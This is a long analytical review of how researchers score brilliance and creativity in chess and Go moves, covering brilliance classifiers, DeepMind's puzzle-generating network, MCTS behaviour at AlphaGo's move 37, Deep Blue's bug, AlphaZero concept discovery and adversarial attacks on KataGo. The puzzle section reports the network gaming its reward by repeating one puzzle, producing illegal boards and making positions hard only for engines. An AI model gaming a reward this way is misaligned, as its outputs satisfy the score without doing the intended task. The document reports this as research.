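Chess annotators put two exclamation marks after a move they consider brilliant and one after a good move. Zaidi and Guerzhoy (2024), in *Predicting User Perception of Move Brilliance in Chess*, trained a classifier to predict the double mark. They took 8,574 games from the 624 most popular Lichess studies (collections of annotated games that users publish). The games contained 820 moves marked brilliant, 1,637 marked good and 4,518 with another non-negative annotation.

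For each move, they ran tree searches from the position before it with two networks, the self-play network of Leela Chess Zero (a very strong engine) and a Maia network that imitates players rated about 1900. Each network ran searches of 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 positions, which gave ten search trees per move. From each tree the researchers computed 398 numbers, including the estimated winning chances before and after the move, whether the engine ranked the move first, and how widely the tree branched. They reasoned that a position leaves much more room for brilliance when it has a single long path to victory than when it has many ways to win.

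Brilliant moves tended to look poor in the 10-position searches and to improve as the searches grew, eventually scoring above the other moves. The Maia network's estimates for them started much lower and never caught up with the strong engine's. A simple classifier given only the winning chances from the largest searches was right 61% of the time. Adding the smaller searches raised this to 68%, and a neural network given all 3,980 numbers reached 79%. These figures average the accuracy on brilliant moves and on other moves, so always giving the same answer would score 50%.

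The classifier was 79% accurate, but it would be less useful on whole games, where brilliant moves are rare. It recognised 71% of the brilliant moves and rejected 85% of the others. If it made mistakes at the same rate in a game of 80 half-moves with one brilliant move, it would wrongly flag about 12 of the other 79.

Zaidi and Guerzhoy also tested whether a weaker player has to miss a move for it to count as brilliant. They replaced Maia's estimate of the winning chances after each move with −1, the value for a certain loss, and left the strong engine's numbers alone. The classifier's brilliance score, which runs from 0 to 1, rose by an average of 0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.047. So the classifier tends to score a move as slightly more brilliant when the weaker engine rates it lower and the strong engine's rating is unchanged. The test measured only how the classifier responds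 to altered inputs, and it collected no new judgments from users.

### Comparing shallow and deep search

In *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (2025), Feng, Veeriah and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted to train a network to compose puzzles, so they needed a score that a computer could calculate for millions of positions without asking anyone. They decided that a good puzzle should have a unique solution that is counter-intuitive, meaning that the winning move looks bad at a glance or in a shallow search but proves good in a deep one.

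For uniqueness they compare the winning chances w that Stockfish's evaluations imply for the two best moves:

w(best move) − w(second-best move) ≥ 0.5

For counter-intuitiveness, let Vₜ be the engine's estimate for the solution after an amount of search t, with V₀ the shallowest estimate and V_T the deepest. Feng and colleagues define three measures:

- search gap = |V_T − V₀|
- area under the curve = ∫ |V_T − Vₜ| dt, taken from t = 0 to T
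- critical point = the smallest t for which |V_T − Vₜ| ≤ ε, where ε is a small tolerance

Suppose a shallow search gives a sacrifice a 10% chance of winning and a deep search gives it 90%. The search gap is 0.8 whether the estimate jumps at depth 8 or at depth 25, but the area and the critical point are larger if it jumps at depth 25.

To test which measures match human judgement, the researchers collected examples from chess books, Lichess puzzles and their own model's early output, and sorted them into counter-intuitive and ordinary ones. They used 84 examples for tuning and 41 for testing. They then ranked the examples by each measure and calculated average precision, which is 1 if every counter-intuitive example ranks above every ordinary one and about 0.5 for a random order. The table gives some results for Stockfish.

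| Measure | Tuning examples | Test examples |
|---|---|---|
| Uniqueness alone | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Search gap | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Area under the curve, by depth | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| Depth at which the evaluation settles | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Depth at which the engine first picks the final move | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Final weighted score | 0.73 | 0.74 |

The gap between shallow and deep evaluations, which is the most natural reading of "looks bad but is good", did no better than chance. What worked was how deep the engine has to search before it first picks the solution. The final score is a weighted sum in which only two measures have any weight:

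counter-intuitiveness = 0.8 × critical depth − 0.1 × (value of the piece captured ÷ 9)

The second term lowers the score of captures, since people look at those first. A queen is worth 9, so capturing one lowers the score by the full 0.1. Feng and colleagues chose this version over two others because it did best on the 41 test examples, so its 0.74 is probably a little too high.

### Training a network on the score

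The puzzle composer is a transformer with 200 million parameters that writes a chess position as a line of text, one symbol at a time. Feng and colleagues first trained it on about 4.4 million Lichess puzzles. They then switched to reinforcement learning, in which the network generates positions, receives a reward for each and becomes more likely to produce the kinds that earned higher rewards. The reward was 1 for a position with a unique solution and a counter-intuitiveness of at least 0.1, 0 for any other legal position and −2 for an illegal one. Stockfish checked 28 million positions in the final run, which took about 175,000 processor hours.

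| Source of positions | Unique solution | Unique and counter-intuitive |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Lichess games | 4.3% | 0.03% |
| Lichess puzzles | 95.3% | 2.1% |
| Network after training on puzzles | 23.4% | 0.22% |
| Network after reinforcement learning | about 20% | 2.5% |

The share of qualifying positions rose elevenfold, to slightly above the share in the puzzles the network had learned from. Nearly all the increase came from more positions being counter-intuitive, since the share with a unique solution hardly changed.

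The first training runs failed. Within several hundred steps, the average reward climbed towards 1 because the network kept producing the same qualifying puzzle. Later in the same runs, it produced mostly illegal positions. A larger bonus for varied output prevented the repetition, but the reward never rose above zero and the network crowded its boards with pieces.

Feng and colleagues therefore withheld the reward from repeats. To earn it, a position had to differ by about six pieces from other qualifying positions in the current batch and in a sample of earlier ones. This stabilised training, but the network then learned to rearrange irrelevant pieces around the same tactic. So they also required the solution to begin with a different move, and withheld the reward from positions that the network generated with too little uncertainty. They also penalised departures from the network's original,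 puzzle-trained behaviour. With all these measures, training stayed stable for 5,000 steps.

Other loopholes also had to be fixed. More than 30% of the generated positions had more pieces of some kind than a chess set contains, such as three black knights. A rule that gave such positions no reward cut this to about 5%. The network also produced positions that are hard only for engines, for example by letting the losing side give a string of pointless checks that lengthen the search. Some well-known checkmating patterns disappeared from its output because their examples in the Lichess data scored below the threshold.

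### What chess players thought of the puzzles

The researchers asked eight players rated 2000 to 2400 on Lichess to judge 40 puzzles, ten from each of four sources. Every puzzle had passed the uniqueness and counter-intuitiveness tests, and the four sets had the same mix of themes, such as sacrifices and retreats. The players saw the puzzles in random order and rated each from 0 to 3.

| Source | Realism | Difficulty | Creativity | Fun | Counter-intuitiveness |
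|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess books | 2.74 | 2.60 | 2.39 | 2.22 | 2.05 |
| Lichess puzzles, highest scores | 2.53 | 2.41 | 1.70 | 1.49 | 1.70 |
| Network's puzzles, highest scores | 2.28 | 2.59 | 2.10 | 1.96 | 1.98 |
| Booklet | 2.59 | 2.39 | 2.48 | 2.56 | 2.12 |

According to the paper's abstract, experts rated its puzzles as more creative, enjoyable and counter-intuitive than book puzzles. That is true only of the booklet, which strong players picked by hand from a shortlist produced by the score. The puzzles selected by the score alone were rated below the books on every measure and were the least realistic of the four groups, though they clearly beat the Lichess puzzles on creativity and fun. The booklet's 0.09-point lead over the books on creativity is much smaller than the variation in the ratings, but its lead on fun is more convincing.

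Feng and colleagues acknowledge that a high reward does not guarantee that people will find a puzzle creative, and they treat human experts as the final judges. They sent the booklet to Amatzia Avni, a master of chess composition, and the grandmasters Jonathan Levitt and Matthew Sadler. Their comments appear in *Evaluating In Silico Creativity* (Veeriah, Barbero and colleagues, 2025). All three admired a puzzle in which White has two rooks beside the black king and a queen stranded on the far side of the board. White gives check with one rook, leaving both rooks open to capture, and then moves the queen back to its own corner instead of saving the remaining rook. From there the queen joins the attack along the long diagonal and prevents Black's queen from giving check. Sadler thought the retreats were typical of engines and hard for people to spot.

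Beyond that one, the experts rarely agreed on which puzzles were best. They found some puzzles trivial and others unrealistic, and thought the collection lacked the depth of composed endgame studies. Levitt judged that the endgames were not yet good enough to win prizes. Avni and Levitt were not entirely independent judges, since the researchers had used themes from their books to sort and select the puzzles.

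### Multiplying newness, value and surprise

Yang and Tuzhilin (2026), in *Towards Defining, Measuring and Leveraging Creativity in AI Applications*, start from Boden's criteria and turn them into a formula:

C = N^α × V^β × S^γ

N is newness, V is value and S is surprise, none of which can be negative. The exponents set how much each one matters, and the researchers estimate them from examples that people have judged. They use the same formula for chess moves and paintings but measure the three quantities differently.

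They multiply newness, surprise and value because they want a move to count as creative only if it has all three. Suppose we rate each from 0 to 1. Giving away a queen for nothing might score 1 for newness, 0.9 for surprise and 0 for value, while a good, unusual move might score 1, 0.5 and 0.6. Adding gives 1.9 for the blunder and 2.1 for the good move, so the two look almost equally creative. Multiplying gives 0 and 0.3. Their own example is a keyboard with rearranged letters, which is new and may be useful but surprises nobody.

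For chess, Yang and Tuzhilin used 94,565 games from a commercial database. The 10,842 games played before 1960 form the initial stock of prior knowledge, and each later year's games join it when that year ends, so the formula compares a move from 2021 with the games played through 2020. Newness is 1 if the move doesn't appear in the stock and 0 otherwise. Value is Stockfish's evaluation at a depth of 15 half-moves.

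To measure surprise, the researchers use a neural network that turns each board into a list of numbers. They represent a move as the difference between the lists before and after it. They then look up every earlier game that reached the same position, average the moves people played there, weighted by frequency, and measure how far the new move is from that average.

This measure of surprise has two weaknesses. Most positions after the opening have no earlier moves to average. Where there are earlier moves, their average can be unlike any move people play. If half the players in a position recaptured and half castled, the average would lie midway between the two moves. Both popular moves would then count as somewhat surprising, while a third move at the midpoint would count as not surprising at all, even if nobody had ever played it.

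Using the evaluation itself as a move's value also causes problems. The evaluation is negative when Black stands better, so it needs rescaling for the formula, and it describes the position more than the move. An obvious recapture in a winning position therefore gets a higher value than a brilliant move that saves a draw, which has an evaluation of 0.00. The DeepMind booklet includes a puzzle in which Black, apparently lost, sacrifices both rooks and then the queen to force a draw by stalemate. If the evaluation were used as the value, the formula would give that defence a creativity of zero.

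To test the formula, Yang and Tuzhilin searched the annotators' comments in the database for words like "creative" and asked three language models whether each comment really concerned creativity. They kept 639 moves on which the models agreed, and 78% of these were creative. Their main measure is the probability that a randomly chosen creative move scores higher than a randomly chosen uncreative one. On these moves, which annotators had already singled out for comment, the formula scored 0.62 and a more flexible version scored 0.64, somewhat better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. The researchers consider this satisfactory, partly because a network that predicted patients' responses to a treatment scored 0.60, but a medical result doesn't show what is possible in chess.

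### One move under all three methods

The quiet rook move from the earlier sections shows where the methods disagree. Its evaluation is +1.40, while the next-best move, recapturing the pawn, is at +0.30. These extra details are also invented.

The classifier of brilliant moves depends on 3,980 numbers, too many for anyone to work out its answer by hand. The rook move fits the pattern the classifier learned, because a short search does not find the threat. We can suppose that the classifier gives the move a score of 0.65, which counts as brilliant.

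For the DeepMind reward, suppose Stockfish first picks the rook move at 0.6 on a scale from 0 (immediately) to 1 (the greatest depth it reaches). The move captures nothing, so its counter-intuitiveness is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, above the threshold of 0.1. But on Lichess's curve, the two best moves have winning chances of 62.6% and 52.8%. The gap of about 0.10 is below the required 0.5, so the position earns no reward.

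For the product formula, suppose that 40 earlier games reached the position and nobody played the rook move, so its newness is 1. If its distance from the average move is 0.5 and all the exponents are 1, its creativity is 1 × 1.40 × 0.5 = 0.70. Changing one fact at a time moves the scores in different ways:

| Version of the position | Classifier | DeepMind reward | Product formula |
|---|---|---|---|
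| As described | 0.65 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Every move except the rook move loses by force | Probably higher | 1 | 0.70 |
| One player made the rook move in a game in 1924 | 0.65 | 0 | 0 |

The DeepMind reward depends heavily on how bad the alternatives are, which suits puzzles because solvers want one right answer. The reward is a poor test for ordinary games, where a subtle move may be only slightly better than a dull one. The product formula doesn't depend on the alternatives, but a single forgotten game can reduce its score to zero.

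### Stand-ins for human expectation

Each score assumes something about what a person would expect in the position, and the choice of stand-in for that expectation matters more than the rest of the calculation.

| Stand-in | Learns from human games | Works in new positions | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak engine with search | Yes | Yes | Search makes its choices less human |
| Shallow search | No | Yes | Engines and people find different moves hard |
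| Earlier games | Yes | No | Few positions recur after the opening |
| Human-move model without search | Yes | Yes | Unreliable for very rare moves |

Maia predicts human moves, but the classifier uses it with up to 100,000 positions of search, and search makes its predictions less accurate. The 10-position searches are probably the closest to a club player's first impression. The classifier's 3,980 inputs also seem to include the probability that Maia's policy gives the move before any search. Zaidi and Guerzhoy did not measure how much this probability contributes, so we don't know whether it accounts for most of the classifier's performance.

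Shallow search is the measure least connected to how people play, because a depth-limited engine predicts their moves poorly. A long backward queen move is hard for people to find because they rarely consider retreating during an attack, while an engine lists it with every other legal move. Conversely, a crowded board slows Stockfish down without making the solution more surprising. The DeepMind network exploited this difference by producing positions that were hard only for engines. Feng and colleagues suggest using Maia in future versions to bring the score closer to what people find surprising.

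Earlier games record what people played, but they cover only positions that have already occurred, and they mix players of different strengths and periods. A human-move model works in any position and can give a different answer for each rating. The other stand-ins, as the researchers used them, give a single answer for everyone.

### Creativity or people's reactions to it

All three groups tuned their scores to people's reactions. Zaidi and Guerzhoy acknowledge this in their title, which refers to users' perception, and they note that experts may have different tastes from anonymous Lichess users. Many of those users could also have known who played the move and who won before adding the exclamation marks.

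The DeepMind score may measure difficulty more than anything else. On about 36,000 Lichess puzzles, it had a correlation of 0.34 with the puzzle's rating, which rises when solvers fail, and 0.02 with popularity, which is based on solvers' votes. Feng and colleagues also cite earlier research in which a score for beauty in chess did not rise with the time an engine needed to solve the problem. Players seem to value something in a good puzzle that search depth doesn't measure.

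Yang and Tuzhilin had language models label whether a comment concerned creativity, and defined creativity in the question as novelty, value and surprise. The labels therefore favour comments that mention the three qualities their formula multiplies, which makes the modest result more disappointing.

Reactions may still be the right thing to measure if being creative means being recognised as creative by competent judges. But competent judges disagree. Some experts admire puzzles in which a king walks across the board while exposed to attack, because this goes against what players learn about keeping the king safe. Others find these puzzles uncreative because solving them is mostly calculation. A score fitted to the average of such opinions may not match any individual expert's opinion.

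The scores also depend on the move and the position, but very little on the player. Someone who had memorised the rook move the night before would get the same score as someone who worked it out at the board. Yang and Tuzhilin's formula could in principle be used to distinguish the two, because prior knowledge can be defined as everything one person has seen, which would give the memorised move a newness of zero. Their chess test used the whole database as prior knowledge instead.

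## Tracing how the engine found the move

The scores for brilliance and creativity do not depend on how the engine found the move. An engine may play a startling move because its network rated the move highly before any search, because a long search overturned a low initial rating, or because of a programming error. To find out which, an analyst needs a record of the move's prior, how often the search tried the move, and how its estimated value changed along the way.

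### The rule that directs the search

AlphaGo, AlphaZero and KataGo use Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each pass, or simulation, starts from the current position and picks a move at every step until it reaches a position that is new to the tree. The program evaluates that position and uses the result to update the average value of every move on the path. At each step it picks the move a with the highest total of

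Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + n(a))

Here Q(a) is the average value of the simulations through the move, P(a) is its prior, n(a) is the number of those simulations, N is the number through the position, and c is a constant that the programmers choose. The second term is the bonus, and because of √N it grows slowly for a move while the search simulates others. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most simulations, since a high average may come from only a few simulations.

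Suppose the favourite has a prior of 0.5 and a strange move has a prior of 0.0001, about what DeepMind reported for move 37 against Lee Sedol. Suppose also that an untried move starts at the value of the position it is played from (its parent in the tree), and that the favourite's average stays at that value too. The values then cancel out, and the strange move gets its first simulation when the two bonuses are equal:

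0.0001 × √N = 0.5 × √N / (1 + n)

This gives n = 4,999, so the favourite needs about 5,000 simulations first. If the other moves soon look worse, the total is also about 5,000. If they look just as good, the search divides its simulations in proportion to the priors, so the favourite gets only half and the total is nearer 10,000.

The constant c drops out of that calculation but affects the result when the values differ. The table assumes that c = 1, that values run from 0 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win), and that the favourite gets nearly all the simulations.

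| Situation | Simulations before the search tries the strange move |
|---|---|
| First try, starting level with the favourite | 5,000 |
| First try, starting 0.01 below the favourite | 18,700 |
| Second try, after the first came out 0.05 below the favourite | about 1 million |

If the first simulation of the strange move instead gives a value 0.05 above the favourite's, the next simulations all go to the strange move for as long as its average stays clearly ahead. After roughly 5,000 more, the strange move has the most simulations and the program plays it. If its value drops as the search goes deeper, the simulations go back to the favourite.

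An engine of this kind therefore needs thousands of simulations that favour a 1-in-10,000 move before playing it. As the last row of the table shows, a sacrifice that the network still rates as bad one move later may not be tried again for a million simulations, so the engine can miss the sort of move that people call brilliant. The published accounts of move 37 give its prior but not its simulation counts or values, so we can't tell how quickly AlphaGo's search came to favour it.

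In AlphaGo the prior came from human games, so the same number measured both how surprising a move was to people and how low a starting probability the search had to overcome. This isn't true of later engines. KataGo's developers train its policy to imitate the results of its own searches (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*), so a move that people would play once in 10,000 games may be the network's first choice before any search. Wang and colleagues estimate that the KataGo network they studied plays about as well as one of Europe's top 100 players without search. When the engine's own prior for a move is high, the discovery happened during training, spread over many games, and the record of a single search will show nothing unusual.

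### Searching by depth in Stockfish and Deep Blue

Stockfish searches a position to a depth of one half-move, then two, then three, without using prior probabilities. It begins each round with the best move from the round before. It uses alpha-beta pruning, which drops a move as soon as the search finds one reply that makes it worse than an alternative already found. Stockfish searches moves late in the order to a shallower depth, and repeats the search at greater depth only if the result beats the current best.

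A move's score in this method is the outcome of best play by both sides, so a single refutation is enough to reject the move at once. In Monte Carlo tree search, a refutation lowers the move's average gradually, as more simulations follow it. Stockfish also searches every legal move in the current position at least shallowly in each round, whereas a tree search may never try a move with a tiny prior. When Stockfish finds a surprising move, its first choice usually changes at a clear depth in the search. Feng and colleagues' score for counter-intuitive puzzles depends mainly on that depth.

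IBM's Deep Blue searched in broadly the same way. Its builders, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), attribute its success partly to special chess chips working in parallel, a complex evaluation function, and search extensions, which follow some lines further than others.

An engine's log can help explain why it chose a move. In game 2 of the 1997 match, Garry Kasparov expected Deep Blue to attack with its queen at move 37. It played a quiet bishop move instead, and he came to suspect that a person had intervened. The chess programmer Robert Hyatt reproduces the log for that move in *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, a discussion on a computer-chess forum. Deep Blue preferred the queen move at depths 9 and 10, with scores of 53 and 55 hundredths of a pawn. At depth 11 the queen move's score fell to 32, and Deep Blue switched to the bishop move, which scored 37.

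Hyatt ran the position through his own program, Crafty, on a faster computer. Crafty also began with the queen move and switched to the bishop move in under half a minute. According to Hyatt, Kasparov believed the queen move won a pawn, but it does not. The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov* recalls that IBM had delayed releasing the logs, and the delay did nothing to calm suspicions. Crafty's result helps because it doesn't depend on trusting IBM.

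### Deep Blue's rook move

Game 1 of the same match also had a surprising move, but its explanation is very different. Kasparov, playing White, was winning when Deep Blue moved a rook to d1 on move 44, which did nothing to stop his pawns. He pushed a pawn, and Deep Blue's team resigned.

Two of the machine's makers have explained the move. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed the chips, wrote in *Behind Deep Blue* that the machine was going to play a different rook move, to f5, which would have prolonged the game, but a bug made it play the losing one. His colleague Joe Hoane fixed the bug that night, according to Hsu. Hsu also wrote that the same bug had made a smaller version of the machine lose a pawn in a training game against the grandmaster Larry Christiansen. He describes that earlier move as random and connects the bug with the way the program managed its time. Campbell told the statistician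 Nate Silver, for the book *The Signal and the Noise*, that the machine could not select a move and picked one at random, as Klint Finley reported in Wired in 2012.

The bug is well documented, but the move's effect on Kasparov is disputed. Andy Boyd of the University of Houston summarises Silver's argument that the move shook Kasparov's confidence because he took it for "a sign of superior intelligence". On this reading, Kasparov's side assumed that Deep Blue had rejected the natural move because it had calculated, many moves ahead, that the natural move lost. Boyd thinks nobody will ever fully know how much this affected Kasparov's play.

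Hyatt calls the connection idle speculation and says he has never seen Kasparov say so. But his own part in the discussion gives Silver some support. He first dismissed the idea of a random move, and another participant pointed out that Hyatt had also suggested the rook move might have been the best one Deep Blue could see, which would imply an extraordinarily deep search. Hyatt accepted that there had been a bug after reading the passages from Hsu's book. If an experienced chess programmer could mistake the move for deep calculation years later, Kasparov's advisers could have done so in 1997.

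Accounts from the time mostly point to game 2. Keene (1997), in *How Kasparov lost*, wrote that month that Kasparov had defeated himself by being "psychologically awed by the machine's calculating ability", and gave his resignation in game 2 as the example. According to a University of Alberta (1997) account, later analysis showed that the final position was a draw. After the match, Kasparov also called game 2 the crucial one. This is good evidence that he overestimated the machine, but it doesn't show that the rook move was the reason.

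Retellings have made the case harder to follow. TIME places the random move in game 2, although Hsu's team had fixed the bug by then. Finley's report links the bug to grandmaster Yasser Seirawan's remark about a refined move made "while ahead". But Deep Blue was losing game 1, so Seirawan must have meant a different move, probably in game 2.

Running the position again is an easy way to catch an error like this one. An engine will seldom repeat a random choice, and if it repeats a faulty one, an engine with different code is unlikely to choose the same move. Move 37 passes a version of this test, since KataGo also chose the shoulder hit after one preliminary exchange.

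### Looking for an idea behind the move

A search log shows how the engine selected a move, but the move may still be an isolated result of calculation. If there is an idea behind it, someone who understands the idea should be able to use it in other positions.

Networks that learn chess without human games develop concepts that people recognise. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many close matches between human concepts and AlphaZero's internal numbers, and these matches emerged as it trained. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers but only 50–65% in its deeper ones.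 The deeper layers may use concepts that people lack, or may only store the familiar ones in a form that is harder to read.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for the unfamiliar concepts and tried to teach them to grandmasters. They treat a concept as a unit of knowledge and represent it as a vector v, a direction in the network's internal numbers. AlphaZero's search supplies the raw material, because it produces a chosen line of play and several worse ones. For each pair of lines, the researchers look for the vector with the smallest total size that satisfies

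v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) at every step t

where z⁺(t) and z⁻(t) are the network's internal numbers t moves into the chosen line and the worse one. Whatever v measures is then at least as strong throughout the plan that AlphaZero prefers. For plans that work by preventing something, they reverse the inequality. Minimising the size of v sets most of its entries to zero, which removes irrelevant information.

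Many vectors found this way are useless or already familiar, so Schut and colleagues filtered them. They started from positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. They then tested whether each concept could be taught to another network. The student was the latest version from AlphaZero's training that agreed with the final network on fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. Requiring such a student removed 97.6% of the concepts. Students learned much more from a concept's examples than from random positions in AlphaZero's games.

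To test for novelty, the researchers tried to rebuild each remaining vector from the main patterns in the network's representation of AlphaZero's games, and then from the patterns in grandmasters' games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns always rebuilt it better, which removed another 27.1%. The comparison uses only games grandmasters have played, so an idea they know but seldom use could be counted as new.

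### Teaching the concepts to grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept, then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred lines. Finally, each solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle belonged to. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

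| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report a statistically significant average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small. With this mix of results, the usual standard error across concepts must be at least about 0.3, so the gain is at most 2.7 times its error instead of seven times. The gain is probably real, but the evidence for it is modest.

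It is also unclear whether the grandmasters learned the particular concepts or simply became readier to choose odd-looking moves because they had seen AlphaZero choose them. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility, though they think grandmasters are less prone to it. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's lines for unrelated concepts would have helped to separate the two explanations, but the researchers ran that kind of comparison only on the student networks.

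One puzzle gives an example of a concept. A grandmaster developed a bishop to the natural square, e3. AlphaZero first puts it on g5, so that Black will push a pawn to h6 to drive it away, and then retreats it to e3. The position is almost the same as after the grandmaster's move, but the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king weaker. Several moves later AlphaZero gives up its queen for a knight and a bishop, and White is better, but would be lost without the pawn on h6.

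Provoking a weakness and sacrificing for long-term gain are both familiar ideas. The grandmaster found the plan combining them in a related puzzle useful but "not natural", and improved from solving none of four puzzles on this concept to solving two of four. Schut and colleagues admit that it may not be clear what the examples of the concept have in common. They can show that the same vector fits several plans and that people get better at finding such plans after studying them, but they can't yet put the idea into words. They cite move 37 as a prominent example of knowledge that only a machine had, but their experiments cover only AlphaZero's chess.

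### Where superhuman Go programs fail

A program can play better than any person without understanding everything a person understands. Wang and colleagues showed this for KataGo. They trained a second program, the attacker, only on games against a fixed copy of KataGo, with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

Their first attacker led KataGo to pass too early and lose on a technicality of the scoring rules used for computer Go. It worked only when KataGo searched very little or not at all. The researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too soon, then trained a new attacker, which gets KataGo to form a large group of stones joined in a closed loop and captures the whole loop.

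| KataGo's search per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 100% of 1,048 games |
| 4,096 simulations | 95.7% of 1,052 games |
| 10 million simulations | 72% |

The first two rows are for the version with the added rule, and the last row is for the original. Wang and colleagues estimate that with 4,096 simulations KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Yet the attacker loses to amateurs. Human experts have learned its method and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

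More search reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. This may be because the search uses the network's values to choose which lines to simulate further. If the network wrongly rates the loop as safe in nearly every position the search reaches, the moves that would save it appear no better than others until the capture is close, when it may be too late.

Attempts to fix this weakness have only partly worked. KataGo's developer added positions from the attacks to its training, but *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a retrained attacker still won 65% of games against the December 2023 version at 4,096 simulations. The developer then added positions from that attacker too. A different attacker, which builds a larger and more oblong loop, won 56% against the May 2024 version at 65,536 simulations. These rates are lower than the original rates, so the training probably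 made KataGo harder to attack. But the new loops differ from the earlier ones in ways that hardly affect correct play, and people handle all of them easily.

This is strong evidence that KataGo lacks a general understanding of when stones are safe, because a player who understood why one loop was in danger would not need separate training for an oblong one. It is weaker evidence about other kinds of move. KataGo may evaluate a fifth-line shoulder hit very well even though it evaluates loops poorly, so an analyst has to test an idea in positions close to the move in question.

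### Shin Jin-seo's match with KataGo

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo by two games to one. He took Black with a two-stone handicap, meaning he had two stones on the board before KataGo's first move. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper's report on the second game, values the handicap at about 17 points.

The time limits also favoured Shin. He had five hours per game, then 30 seconds a move. KataGo had to move within 20 seconds and could not calculate during his turns. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a report on the deciding game, describes the extra time as a single 30-second period.

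| Game | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 | Shin lost |
| 2 (19 July) | Shin won by 4.5 points |
| 3 (21 July) | Shin won by 11.5 points |

The wins were still an achievement. According to IT之家's *韩国棋手申真谞再战围棋AI KataGo，受让两子扳平比分* (2026), Shin was the first professional to beat KataGo with a two-stone handicap in an official match, and few people had expected him to win the series. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* wrongly calls him the first human to defeat KataGo. People had already beaten it with the loop attack.

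The reports do not describe Shin using that attack. In the second game he chose a large, well-studied corner sequence that settled much of the board early, leaving KataGo less room to catch up. In the third he avoided big fights and concentrated on secure territory. If the handicap was worth 17 or 18 points, KataGo still recovered about 13 in the second game and about 6 in the third. Shin would have lost both games if he had played equally well without the handicap. His wins therefore suggest that the best human player is within about two stones of KataGo at 20 seconds a move, but they are little evidence of whether KataGo has gaps in its understanding.

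The newspaper's report on the second game also explains why people find KataGo hard to fight. When KataGo attacks or leaves a weak group undefended, its opponent is almost certain that it has already worked out the continuation. Against the loop attack, however, KataGo leaves a weak group undefended because it has misjudged the danger.

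## Deciding whether "creative" is the right word

Philosophers disagree about what makes a move creative, so even a complete log of AlphaGo's search at move 37 would not settle whether that move was creative. Some judge the move alone, while others consider how the program found it or question whether a program without intentions can create anything.

### Judging the move alone

The simplest argument in AlphaGo's favour ignores how the program works:

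1. An idea that is new, surprising and valuable is creative, whatever produced it.
2. Move 37 was new, surprising and valuable.
3. So move 37 was creative.

The claim about move 37 is fairly secure. KataGo chose the same move after one preliminary exchange, which is evidence of the move's value. As evidence that the move was new, *Machine creativity* (Albert Silver, 2016), an article on a chess news site, quotes the match commentator Michael Redmond, who said it was very different from anything he had seen before, though one professional's memory is less thorough than a search of the records. The article also quotes David Silver of DeepMind, who confirms that the 1-in-10,000 figure came from AlphaGo's model of human moves, so it does measure how surprising the move was to people.

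Most of the dispute is about whether the origin of an idea matters. The psychologist Teresa Amabile thinks it does not. *Creativity Reconsidered* (Pearson, Dennis and Cheong, 2026) quotes her view that judges who find a product novel in its field and suitable for its purpose shouldn't need to know where it came from. The philosopher Berys Gaut imagines someone who knocks over some paints in a studio and happens to produce a beautiful, original picture. The picture is new and valuable, but the person was only lucky. A similar accident happened in chess in 1997, when a bug made Deep Blue play a random rook move. That move was bad, but if the bug had picked a brilliant sacrifice, nothing on the board would have distinguished it from a creative one.

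A defender of the product view can reply that the lucky sacrifice would be a creative move by a machine that had shown no creativity. But people who argue from the product usually want to call the program itself creative, as Lee Sedol did with AlphaGo. To support that claim, we need to know something about how the program produces its moves.

### Bushinsky's case for chess engines

Years before AlphaGo, Shay Bushinsky, who co-wrote the chess engine Junior, made the bolder claim in *Deus Ex Machina* (2009) that a spectator could not tell a brilliant computer game from one of Kasparov's, and that people now played like machines while machines played the way people used to.

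*Producing creative chess through chess engine selfplay* (De Wulf, 2021) summarises Bushinsky's reasoning. He took his criteria for creativity from Edward de Bono's idea of lateral thinking, including nonconformism, provocation, flexibility and casting doubt. In 2003 Bushinsky's program Deep Junior sacrificed a bishop against Kasparov for no immediate gain, which people had once thought no machine would do. It also found a new line in the Sicilian Defence, a popular opening, that gives up three pawns. Bushinsky argued that creativity goes with playing strength, and concluded that engines were already more creative at chess than people.

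The link with strength is plausible, since a stronger engine will find more good moves that people overlook. But if that is all creativity means, an engine would become less creative as people caught up with it, even if the engine never changed. Nonconformism is also awkward to attribute to an engine. Bushinsky explains engines' originality by their lack of prejudice, which would mean they have no conventions to defy.

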